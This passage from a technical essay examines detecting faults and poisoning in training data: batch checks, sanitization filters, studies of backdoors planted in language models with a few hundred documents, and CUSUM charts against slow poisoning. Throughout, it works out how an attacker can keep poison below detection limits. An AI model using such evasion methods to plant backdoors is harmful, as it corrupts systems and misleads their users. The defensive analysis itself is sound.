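Besides these artificial faults, Microsoft's engineers told the researchers about three real incidents, and the program detected all three. In one, a daily file suddenly grew from about 4 kilobytes to 21. These are the only real faults in the study, but three are too few to estimate recall.

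The check was most precise with 28 days of history, though 7 and 14 days came close. Leaving out the rules that compare two batches directly made little difference, so an operator can keep a few numbers from each past run and delete the data.

The program treats past runs as free of faults, because engineers usually check the first few runs of a new pipeline by hand. It will therefore miss a fault that has been there from the start, such as the −1 for unknown domains.

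### Looking for a similar day

The methods so far check each metric against its own limits. In 2021, Redyuk and colleagues proposed comparing whole days instead. As Shankar and colleagues describe the method, it computes seven statistics for each column, including its completeness, mean and largest value, and combines them into one list for the day. It then measures how far this list is from the most similar past lists. A Saturday can count as normal because it resembles earlier Saturdays, even if it is very different from the average day.

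The method raised too many false alarms on Meta's data. Shankar and colleagues blame this partly on how it treats all columns as equally important, and partly on how it puts numbers of different sizes on one scale. They say it rescales each day's list so that the smallest number becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.

A shortened list from the mail feed shows what goes wrong. On a normal day, the completeness of domain age is 0.98, the mean number of links is 2 and the mean domain age is 1,200. After rescaling, these become 0, 0.00085 and 1. When the lookup service switches from days to hours, the mean age rises to 28,800, and the rescaled list is 0, 0.000035 and 1. The mean age is 24 times larger, but its rescaled value is still 1 because it is still the largest number in the list. Only the rescaled value for links changes, even though the mean number of links is still 2.

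GATE, the detector that Shankar and colleagues built for Meta, also looks for similar days but prepares the numbers differently. It first groups columns that tend to move together, using daily statistics from about a month of data. Meta's near-duplicate columns on video watching, for example, would probably end up in the same group.

Next, it computes six statistics for every column: completeness, mean, standard deviation, the number of different values, the share of the most common value, and the Wasserstein distance from the day before. It expresses each one as a number of standard deviations from its average over the past seven days. This puts completeness and domain age on the same scale, and a total that grows every day no longer looks abnormal just because it has reached a new high. GATE then averages the absolute values of these deviations within each group. With six statistics and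 100 groups, this gives 600 numbers per day.

Finally, it measures the distance from today's 600 numbers to those of the most similar past days and raises an alarm if the average distance is unusually large. It leaves out past days known to have damaged the model, so the operator has to keep a record of those days.

Grouping keeps one fault that affects fifty related columns from counting as fifty faults, but it can also hide a fault in a single column. Suppose one column in a group of fifty has moved by 15 standard deviations and the others by 0.8, which is normal variation. The group's average rises only from 0.8 to about 1.1. The model may not need the broken column if the other 49 carry the same information, but a column can move with its group for months and still contain information that the others don't.

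The groups also help engineers find the cause of an alarm. At Meta, a model with more than 10,000 columns had been performing badly for several days. Most of its columns had at least one unusual statistic, so checking them one by one didn't help. The most unusual group consisted mostly of columns about audio, which pointed to an audio bug.

Shankar and colleagues compared GATE with the method of Redyuk and colleagues on two datasets from Instagram, measuring precision at 90% recall. Their best method improved precision by a factor of 2.9 on average on the first dataset and 1.3 on the second. GATE came first or joint first in every comparison.

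Unlike the tests at Microsoft, these used real days on which a real model did worse, but each dataset covers only a month. Under the strictest definition of failure, 17% of the days in the first dataset were bad, or about five. Catching four of the five is only 80% recall, so a detector has to catch all five to reach 90%, and its precision depends on how many good days it flags in order to catch the least obvious bad one. A detector that flagged all 30 days would have a precision of 17%. One that flagged only ten, including the five bad ones, would have 50%, so precision can triple because of how a detector classifies twenty days.

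The improvement was smaller on the second dataset partly because so many of its days were bad. Under the loosest definition, 59% of its days were failures, so flagging every day would have given a precision of 59%, and a perfect detector could improve on that only by a factor of 1.7. GATE's average precision, a measure that covers all possible alarm thresholds, was about 90% of the older method's on this dataset. Shankar and colleagues suggest that the older method may suit pipelines that fail this often.

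Both datasets come from the summer of 2022, so they don't include Christmas or the autumn sales, when harmless changes in behaviour are largest. The definition of a bad day also included a sharp fall in clicks, which may come from a broken logger or from users being on holiday. The study measured how well GATE predicts trouble for the model, and it doesn't separate faults from drift.

GATE is also the detector whose first week of alerts meant little, because it had too few past days for comparison.

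### The proof that a changing threshold can win

A recent theorem seems to settle the matter in favour of adaptive limits. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, consider a model that makes predictions on a stream of data while a drift detector watches. The detector computes a statistic from recent data, such as the rise in the model's error rate, and raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold θ. The alarm causes the model to adapt, for example by retraining on the new data. They judge a threshold by the accuracy A of the model's predictions over the whole stream D, and prove that

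max over changing thresholds of A(θ₁, θ₂, …; D) ≥ max over constant thresholds of A(θ; D)

The best sequence of thresholds is at least as good as the best single threshold, because a sequence can repeat the same value every day. Lu and colleagues call the changing threshold "strictly superior", but the inequality allows the two to be equal. They will be equal if the data never drifts and the best policy is to leave the model alone.

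A changing threshold does better than a fixed one when different parts of the stream need different settings. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first half of a stream is noisy and the second half is calm but drifts. A high threshold gives 88% accuracy in the first half but reacts too late in the second, where it gives 84%. A low threshold causes needless retraining in the first half, where it gives 80%, but gives 90% in the second. Over the whole stream, the high threshold averages 86% and the low one 85%. Switching from high to low at the midpoint could average 89%, provided the model starts the second half in as good a state as it would have under the low threshold.

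But making that switch requires knowing when the noise will end. The theorem compares the best sequence of thresholds with the best constant one, both chosen with the whole stream in view, so it doesn't imply that any rule for changing the threshold along the way will beat a well-chosen constant.

Lu and colleagues propose such a rule. When the detector raises an alarm, the program runs three copies of the model side by side for a few batches. The first has adapted to the previous batch, as if the alarm had come too late. The second has adapted to the current batch, and the third hasn't adapted at all, as if the alarm were false. The program lowers the threshold if the first copy predicts best and raises it if the third does. It then continues with whichever copy predicted best.

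On a stream of flight records, this reduced alarms from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. The stream has 58 batches, according to a longer preprint by Lu and colleagues, so the original detector had signaled a need for adaptation in well over half of them.

Across their experiments, the rule usually helped, though less reliably on real data. With a simple classifier, it lowered accuracy in 10 of 48 comparisons on three real-world streams and in 1 of 80 on artificial ones. Lu and colleagues attribute such losses to chance, because the trial after each alarm is brief. The constant thresholds came from the papers that introduced each detector and weren't the best constants for each stream, so the experiments show that the rule often beats a default setting, a weaker claim than the theorem's.

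Two of the assumptions matter for checks on training data. In this setting, an alarm causes the model to learn from the new data, whereas an alarm from a batch check is a signal for the operator to keep the data out. If a poisoned batch set off the drift detector, the model would adapt to it. The three-way trial might not undo this, because it scores each copy on the labels of the batches that follow, and an attacker may also have supplied some of those.

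The other assumption is that the stream D is the same on both sides of the inequality, which means the data may drift but doesn't respond to the threshold. Neither the theorem nor the experiments include an adversary, so they don't show what happens when somebody chooses data to stay within the threshold or to move it.

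## The case against relying on either: poison that barely changes the statistics

An attacker may hardly have to try to stay within a threshold. Suppose someone replaces 100 of the 10,000 records in a day's mail feed with poisoned ones. The other 9,900 are unchanged, and they almost entirely determine every share and curve that a batch check computes. If 100 records are enough to do harm, it makes little difference whether an engineer set the limits by hand or a program learned them from past batches.

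### How far a small share can move a statistic

Let ε here be the share of the batch that the attacker replaces, in this case 1%. Take any yes-or-no question about a record, such as whether its label is "spam" or whether its domain is younger than 1,200 days. Replacing one record out of n changes the share of yeses by at most 1/n, so replacing εn records changes it by at most ε. If P is the share of yeses among the clean records and R the share among the poisoned ones, the share in the poisoned batch is on average

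Q = (1 − ε)·P + ε·R

and the shift is

Q − P = ε·(R − P)

Since R and P both lie between 0 and 1, the shift cannot exceed ε in either direction. If the answer is yes for the same share of poisoned records as of clean ones, the shift is zero.

The L-infinity distance and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D each measure the largest change in the share of records that meet a yes-or-no condition. Apart from sampling noise, replacing a share ε of the batch cannot move either by more than ε. Checking several columns together doesn't raise this limit, because "a legitimate message with more than five links from a young domain" is also a yes-or-no condition. An attacker who can only add records has slightly less effect, since 100 records added to 10,000 make up 0.99% of the enlarged batch.

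The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm at the 5% level when the distance between two batches of 10,000 records exceeds about 0.019. Poisoning 100 records in one batch can add at most 0.01, so it can trigger an alarm only in combination with sampling noise. The poison is easiest to detect when all 100 records are at one end of the range, for example with a domain age of zero. If each day's mail were an independent sample from the same source, the test would then flag about 17% of the poisoned days, compared with 5% of the clean ones. If the poisoned records had ordinary domain ages, it would flag only about 5% of the poisoned days.

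Limits learned from past batches have the same problem. If the distance between ordinary days is rarely above 0.015, a program might learn a limit of 0.03, and poisoning 1% of the records cannot raise the distance from 0.015 to 0.03. On a day when spam would have made up 30% of the feed, the attacker's 100 records can move that share to anywhere between 29.7% and 30.7%, well inside the seven-day band of 25.3% to 34.7%.

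Means are different because a single extreme value can shift them a long way. A range rule limits the shift. If the rule caps domain age at 20,000 days, 100 records at that age raise the mean from 1,200 days to 1,388, which the band learned from the past week, 1,140 to 1,260, would catch. But the attacker can avoid the alarm by keeping the average age of the poisoned records below about 7,200 days, which matters little to someone whose aim is to get a forged bank letter past the filter.

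A larger batch reduces noise, which makes poison easier to detect if the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, but detection gets harder if the attacker controls a fixed number of records. The share of k poisoned records in a batch of n is k/n, which falls faster than the test's critical distance, which is proportional to 1/√n. With 250 poisoned records, the two are equal at about 17,000 records per batch. In a batch of a million, the 250 records can move D by at most 0.00025, while the critical distance is 0.0019.

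The bound applies only to what a check can detect. The harm a small share of records can do has to be measured, and it depends on the model and the other defences in place.

### Filters that judge records one at a time

A record can be unusual without shifting any average, so an operator might try to drop suspicious records before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters. Each scores every record and discards the 5% of each class that look most anomalous.

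| Filter | Records it drops | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | those far from the average of their class | essential: without it, poison could lie arbitrarily far out |
| Slab | those far from the class average along the line joining the two averages | lowered the error by a few points |
| Loss | those that a model trained on the whole set fits badly | lowered the error by a few points on spam |
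| Subspace | those that depart from the data's main patterns of variation | almost nothing |
| Nearest neighbours | those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | almost nothing |

The attacker could add up to 3% poisoned records and tried to maximize the resulting model's errors on ordinary data. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and counted an attack as successful only if it did substantial damage against all of them. The models were linear classifiers, which add up weighted features such as word counts. On Enron emails, the best attack raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, it raised the error of a positive-or-negative classifier from 12% to 29%.

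The Enron training set has 4,137 messages, so 3% is about 124 records, which make up 2.9% of the enlarged set. For samples of this size, the critical distance in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is just under 3.0%. A test on any one column could therefore easily have missed an attack that multiplied the error by eight.

The filters failed because they compare each record with other records, some of which the attacker supplied. The nearest-neighbour filter can easily spot one strange record far from all others, but when six strange records are close together, each is only a small distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour. For the loss filter, fitting a single odd record reduces the model's training loss only slightly, but fitting a group of similar ones reduces it more, and once the model has fitted the group, none of its records has a high loss. A large enough group also becomes one of the "main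 patterns" that the subspace filter compares everything else with.

The two filters based on class averages are harder to fool this way, since 3% of the records can hardly move an average once the filter has removed the extreme ones. Against these filters, the attacker chose the most damaging records within the permitted distance. An operator could also delete repeated records, but Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker can vary the copies slightly. They conclude that anomaly detectors work well against independent faults, such as natural noise, but poorly against records that someone has placed together on purpose.

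The filters worked against less careful attackers, stopping every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried. With the loss filter in place, an improved version of one of these attacks raised the spam error only to 10% when it wasn't designed around that filter, but to nearly 24% when it was. The loss filter also regained much of its effectiveness when the attacker misjudged how the defender trained the model, for example by assuming a different loss function. Keeping such details private therefore gives an operator some protection, at least for a time.

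Stronger regularization, a penalty that stops a model from relying too much on any one feature, generally made the attacks more damaging. It reduces the effect of each record, but it also left the model unable to fit the poisoned and clean records at the same time.

The results varied a lot between datasets. With the same 3% of poison, the error rose from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish but hardly changed on handwritten ones and sevens, which fits the guarantees that Steinhardt and colleagues had calculated for these images a year earlier. The attacker also had the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The filters were automatic, so nobody read the poisoned messages. Their word counts were valid under the dataset's rules but might not have corresponded to any sentence a person would write.

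Testing the model on trusted data also reveals an attack that raises the error to 24%. It is harder to detect an attack that doesn't change the model's performance on ordinary inputs.

### A few hundred documents in a language model

Developers train large language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web. Researchers long described the threat of poisoning as a percentage of that text. If an attacker needed 0.1% of it, poisoning a large model would take an impractical amount of writing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

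The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. A token is a word or part of a word. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

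The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text, and in the poisoned models perplexity rose by more than 200.

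The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% (about one token in 620,000) for the largest. No test on the overall distribution of words has a realistic chance of finding poison that rare.

Souly and colleagues also continued the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true of fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model with a smaller set of chosen examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. Larger models see more clean text, but they also need fewer examples to learn, and the two effects seem roughly to cancel.

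The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not apply to every attack. Souly and colleagues tested a few simple behaviours, and a more complicated one might need more examples. Continued training on clean text also weakened the German-language trigger, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In the main experiment, the poisoned documents entered the training set without being filtered, although a document that breaks off into random tokens is about the easiest kind of poison to recognise. The experiment therefore shows how few poisoned documents are enough once they are in the training set, but it didn't test how many would get past a filter.

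Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that planted behaviour can survive such training on clean data and argues that filters would need near-perfect recall to prevent it.

False statements in fluent prose are harder to recognise than gibberish. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports a simulated attack that replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the standard public tests of medical language models. NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of the researchers work, described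 the test scores as unexpected. Such tests may therefore fail to catch poison that the data checks missed.

Alber and colleagues proposed a defence that works on the model's answers. Their program compares each medical claim with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines precision and recall:

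F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If 91.9% is the recall, the precision is about 80%, so about one alert in five was false. The knowledge graph is a strictly fixed reference, since no training document can change it, but it covers only facts that someone has already entered. Carew, who reviewed the study for clinicians at JournalFeed, considers its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation.

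### What the usual text filters remove

Before training on web pages, developers remove duplicates, pages in the wrong language and low-quality text, and these steps might remove poison as well. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poison would get through if an attacker left it in the comment sections of ordinary websites. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the attack by inserting text into stored copies of pages.

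The estimate multiplies three probabilities. In a sample of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. When a standard program extracted the text from those pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived. Of the pages that still contained them, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attempt to poison a random page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. For comparison, 0.13% of the documents in such a collection is about twice Wikipedia's share.

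The last factor reflects how much of the web the filters discard, not how well they detect poison. They removed 94.5% of the pages with inserted comments, but they also removed 92.8% of the pages with their original comments, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect of the poison on whether a page survived. The attacker must make many more attempts to get poison through, but the poisoned fraction of the accepted data stays almost unchanged.

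Removing duplicate documents made no difference to whether the inserted comments survived. The comments averaged 37.5 words, so two pages with the same comment would still differ in nearly everything else.

Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments affect a model by training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text with added claims that one company was better than a rival. They measured how often a model gave the favoured company's name a higher probability than the rival's. When the claims made up 0.1% of tokens, this rate rose from 52.5% to 71.5% in the largest model, and at 0.001% it reached 63.7%. Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect, leaving the rate at 54.0% for the higher dose, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. Larger models kept less of the effect than small ones. The estimate of 0.13% also comes from one public set of filters, and commercial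 developers may use stricter ones.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared several published collections of poisoned text with clean versions of the same material. The share of text that survived filtering differed between the two versions by at most 6.4 percentage points across various pipelines, and the poisoned version sometimes survived more often. The study also examined Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately faulty text for web crawlers to collect. This text was well written, so a widely used quality classifier that had learned to recognise good writing rated 42.6% of it good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

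Fine-tuning data is smaller, so operators can inspect it more closely. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), two filters with rules about words and format rejected none of the poisoned conversations, and a language model trained to recognise unsafe replies rejected between 0.4% and 0.6%. The conversations steered users towards a target the attacker chose without containing anything a safety filter is meant to catch. The experiment did not test checks on who had contributed each conversation.

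### Where a few records can still stand out

The bound of ε limits how much a share can change, but whether the change is noticeable depends on how much that share normally varies. Shares of common properties vary more than shares of rare ones. If a property has probability p, its count in a batch of n independent records has a standard deviation of √(n·p·(1 − p)). For spam in the mail feed, this is about 46 records, so 100 extra ones are barely noticeable. For a property that normally occurs in one message out of 10,000, the standard deviation is about one record, so 100 extra ones would stand out.

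Suppose accounts less than a week old normally send 1% of the feed, or 100 reports a day, with a standard deviation of about 10. If 90 of the attacker's 100 reports come from such accounts, the count rises to about 190, nine standard deviations above normal. The share rises by only 0.9 percentage points, as the bound requires, but a check on this metric would almost certainly catch it. In practice the normal count would vary more, for instance after an advertising campaign, and an attacker willing to open accounts months ahead would avoid the alarm.

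An attacker can't pass provenance checks, which look at where each record came from, just by writing more ordinary text. Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, treating comments separately from the main text, and comparing successive copies of a page to find newly added comments.

Near-duplicates are another possible sign of poisoning. Twenty almost identical bank letters among 10,000 messages barely change the averages, but they form a conspicuous group. Newsletters form such groups too, so the mail provider would have to look for something more specific, such as twenty near-copies that new accounts have all marked "legitimate", and someone would have to think of that combination beforehand.

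A representation-based filter is meant to avoid this guesswork. A neural network converts each record into long lists of numbers that summarise the features it has learned to detect, and records with a common trigger may have similar lists. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes spectral signatures, a 2018 method that treats these lists as points in space, looks for unusual directions in that space, and drops the records that lie far along them.

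The reason it can work is that variance, unlike a share, is not limited by ε. Suppose the clean records have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and a fraction ε of poisoned records, equally spread out, lies at a distance d from them. The variance of the whole batch along that direction is

1 + ε·(1 − ε)·d²

With ε = 1% and d = 10, the variance is 1.99. Poisoning one record in a hundred has nearly doubled it, so the direction stands out, and most of the records far along it are poisoned. With d = 2, the variance is only 1.04, and many clean records lie as far out as the poisoned ones. Detection therefore depends on how far apart the model's representation places poisoned and clean records.

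An attacker can keep that distance small. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) measured it for an attack on models that process images and text. The attack used a common word as its trigger and planted a response related to that word in meaning. When a standard image-and-text model compared the records, the distances for clean and poisoned records largely overlapped, so no threshold could separate them well.

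The anomaly detectors in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) did little better. The study mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a set of mathematics problems and set the detectors to flag 2%, which is about the true share of poison and a figure a real operator wouldn't know. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, which means it found somewhat fewer than four in ten, since it flagged about as many examples as were poisoned.

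Other filters measure a record's effect on the model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) assumes that a few records can change a model's behaviour only if each has an unusually large effect. It estimates this effect, called influence, as the change in the model's errors on trusted examples when a training record is given slightly more weight. It then checks the meaning of the highest-influence records more closely. The operator has to train a model on the suspect data before computing these scores, which is practical for a small model but takes a lot of compute for one that is retrained every night.

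*f-INE* (2025) tested such a ranking on a small fine-tuning set that included instructions biased against a politician. When the program ranked all records by their influence on answers about that politician, the top 20% contained more than 60% of the biased instructions. An earlier method found 44%, and a random ranking would find 20%. This is useful if a person can read the top fifth of the data, but dropping it all would remove many clean records and still leave more than a third of the poison. The program was also given the subject of the attack, while the mail provider usually wouldn't know which sender an attacker had in mind.

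*GradSentry* (2026) does without a suspected target. For each record, it computes the gradient, the adjustment that the record would cause in the model's parameters during training. It then measures how evenly this adjustment spreads over different directions, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the adjustment in direction i. An adjustment split equally among four directions has an entropy of 1.39, while one with 97% in a single direction and 1% in each of the other three has an entropy of 0.17. In the experiments, poisoned records had higher entropy than clean ones, and the program learned its threshold from the scores in the dataset. The paper reports good detection across different attacks and poison fractions, but only for fine-tuning. Computing a separate gradient for every record also takes a lot of memory.

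Operators rarely know how much poison to expect, so *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for image-text pairs, uses the collection itself to estimate how much to remove. It relies on agreement between rankings of the same records by different features. The study assumes an attacker who knows the training task, the type of model and the defences already in public use. Koh and colleagues' experience suggests waiting to rely on TraceGuard until it has been tested against an attack designed specifically to evade it.

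The more poisoned records an attacker can supply, the larger the share a filter has to catch. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed and attacks with 250 succeeded. A filter that caught 90% of the poison would reduce 250 documents to 25, which should be too few. But an attacker who could submit 2,500 would still get 250 through, and the filter would have to catch 96% to let only 100 through.

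## Small deviations that add up over many batches

An attacker who can't get enough poison through in one batch can spread it over many. Suppose the mail provider keeps accepted batches for 30 days and trains its filter on all of them, about 300,000 records. If 100 poisoned records pass the check every day, the filter trains on 3,000 of them. That is only 1% of the data, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned records mattered more than their share of the training set.

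A threshold set in advance can't prevent small deviations from adding up if it applies to each batch separately. Suppose the share of spam averaged 30% over 60 inspected days, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, or 50 records, after a correction for weekends. Let x(t) be the deviation on day t from this frozen average, in standard deviations. A check with a limit of 3 accepts any batch with x between −3 and 3, or a share from 28.5% to 31.5%. If an attacker raises the share to 31.5% on Monday, this doesn't affect Tuesday's check, so the attacker can raise it to 31.5% again. After 30 such days, the deviations add up to 90 standard deviations, or about 4,500 extra spam labels.

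A single day near the limit could be chance, but 30 in a row could not, because random ups and downs partly cancel. If each day's deviation is measured in standard deviations, the sum of 30 independent days has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5. Thirty days at 3 standard deviations each add up to 90, which is more than 16 times that. A check that adds the days together can therefore catch an attack that looks like noise on each day.

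### A running total with a daily deduction

The best-known check of this kind is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control. It starts at S(0) = 0 and updates a total with every batch:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

It raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds h. Subtracting k keeps ordinary noise from building up. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of low values can't offset a later rise. A second total, with −x(t) in place of x(t), detects falls in the same way.

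Here are six days of the mail feed with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Day | Share of spam | x | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.60% | −0.8 | 0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.3, so 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30.80% | 1.6 | 0 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 31.05% | 2.1 | 1.1 + 2.1 − 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 30.45% | 0.9 | 2.7 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 31.15% | 2.3 | 3.1 + 2.3 − 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 30.95% | 1.9 | 4.9 + 1.9 − 0.5 | 6.3 |

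No day's deviation comes near a limit of 3, but the total passes 5 on the sixth day. The total was last at zero on day 1, so the engineer should look at days 2 to 6. Over those five days the average deviation was k + S/5 = 0.5 + 6.3/5 = 1.76 standard deviations, so the new level is about 30.9% spam.

The point where CUSUM's running total last left zero is only a rough guide to when a shift began. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, works through 15 simulated readings whose mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth reading on. No reading crosses a limit of 3 standard deviations. CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth reading, but its total has been above zero since the second, so an engineer who went by the last zero would start looking six readings too early. The estimate of the new mean is also too low because it includes readings from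 before the shift.

The formula also limits what an attacker can do with complete control of the metric. Each day, S(t) is at least S(t−1) + x(t) − k. Adding this up over n accepted batches gives

x(1) + … + x(n) ≤ S(n) − S(0) + k·n ≤ h + k·n

Over 30 batches, the limit is 5 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 standard deviations, compared with 90 for the check without memory. In the mail feed, that is about 1,000 extra spam labels instead of 4,500. Since the total is never negative, the same limit applies to any 30 consecutive batches, whenever the attack begins. Over longer periods h matters less, and the limit for the check without memory approaches six times (3 / 0.5) the limit for the check with memory.

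The attacker can spread this allowance evenly over 30 days, at 0.67 a day, or use 5.5 on the first day and 0.5 a day after that. The first-day jump would exceed the simpler limit of 3, so it makes sense to run both checks.

### How long an alarm takes

An attacker rarely controls a metric exactly, because most of the batch comes from other people. Statisticians therefore describe a check by its average run length, the average number of batches until it raises an alarm. For a check that uses only the current batch, this is one divided by the chance of an alarm on any one batch. If an attacker shifts the average up by 1 standard deviation, a batch exceeds a limit of 3 standard deviations whenever noise adds at least 2 more. That happens 2.3% of the time, so the average wait is about 44 batches.

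CUSUM's run lengths have to be computed numerically. The waits below come from the same textbook chapter, except those for a shift of 0.25, which come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, a guide by the statistics software maker JMP. They assume that daily values are independent and follow a bell curve. The other columns apply these waits to an attacker who adds messages marked "spam" to the mail feed every day.

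| Shift | Poisoned records a day | Average wait, limit of 3 | Average wait, CUSUM | Poison accepted first, limit of 3 | Poison accepted first, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 370 | 465 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 18 | 281 | 139 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 155 | 38 | 5,500 | 1,300 |
| 1 | 72 | 44 | 10.4 | 3,100 | 670 |
| 2 | 145 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 770 | 440 |
| 3 | 219 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 220 | 340 |

With these settings, CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the limit of 3 and still catches a shift of 1 more than four times as fast. It is slower only for large shifts.

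The last column matters more to an attacker. A smaller daily dose gets more poison past CUSUM in total, because the time before the first alarm grows faster than the dose shrinks. An attacker who adds 18 records a day instead of 72 can expect to place nearly four times as many in total before that alarm, if they can wait four and a half months. Once the alarm is raised, the engineer still has to recognise it as genuine.

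Remembering past batches helps little against an attack that needs only one. The twenty near-copies of a forged bank letter, for example, lower the day's share of spam by 0.06 percentage points, or 0.12 standard deviations, and if they work, the attacker has no reason to send more the next day.

### What memory costs

CUSUM also adds up legitimate changes. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends these charts for finding gradual drift. That suits a factory, where drift usually means that a machine is wearing out, but drift in a mail feed may only reflect real changes in the mail. Suppose the true share of spam again grows by half a percentage point, or 1 standard deviation, a month. Without noise, the daily deviation reaches 0.5 standard deviations after 15 days, the total starts to climb, and CUSUM raises an alarm on day 32. If the engineer resets the total but keeps the old average, the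 next alarm comes eight days later. The same growth would take three months to reach a fixed limit of 3 standard deviations and ten months to reach the hand-set limit of 5 percentage points.

The engineer will therefore have to replace the frozen average fairly often, and each replacement could let poisoned batches into the new reference.

Shorter events can also set off the alarm. If a harmless advertising campaign raises the share by 1.3 standard deviations for a week, the total gains 0.8 a day and reaches 5.6. The published waiting times don't account for this, because they are calculated as if each day's noise were independent of the previous day's.

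They also assume that the operator knows the true average. An average taken over 60 days has a standard error of 1/√60, or 0.13 standard deviations, so about one time in twenty it will be wrong by 0.25 or more. An error of 0.25 affects CUSUM as much as a shift of 0.25, so false alarms would come every 139 batches instead of every 465.

An attacker runs little risk of detection with a shift smaller than k. With exact control of the metric, they could keep x at 0.5 indefinitely, adding about 36 records a day, or 13,000 a year, and the check's total would never leave zero. The provider could choose a smaller k, but the check would then tolerate less honest drift. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k for catching a particular shift is half that shift, and a check with a small k reacts slowly to large shifts. The provider has to decide how much lasting change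 to ignore, and an attacker can make changes up to that amount.

Resetting the total to zero after a false alarm lets an attacker raise it by the full h again before the next alarm. One remedy is to restart the total at h/2. According to the textbook chapter, this reduces the average time to detect a shift of 1 from 10.4 batches to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 batches to 430.

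### Checks that forget and checks that follow

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) also combines past batches, but it gives older ones less and less weight:

z(t) = λ·x(t) + (1 − λ)·z(t−1)

With λ = 0.2, today's value makes up 20% of the weighted average z, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. The check raises an alarm when z is too far from zero. In the textbook chapter, a version whose limit settles at 0.98 takes an average of 465 batches to raise an alarm when there is no shift, 40 when the shift is 0.5 and 10.4 when it is 1. These waits are almost the same as CUSUM's.

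The two checks can perform equally well in the usual tables, but they differ considerably against an attacker with exact control. Once z has reached 0.98, it stays there if x is 0.98 every day, because each new deviation offsets the fading of the old ones. Over 30 batches, the attacker can accumulate about 33 standard deviations, compared with 20 under CUSUM. Over a year, the total is nearly twice what CUSUM allows.

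The Page–Hinkley test adds up deviations much as CUSUM does, but measures them from the average of all the data so far. A steady rise pulls that average up and makes later deviations look smaller. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent values and tries every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ too much, it drops the older part.

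Lu and colleagues classify adaptive windows as a refinement of detectors that track a model's error rate. Dropping old data makes sense in that setting, but when checking for poison, the older data may be the only clean data.

### Tests with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

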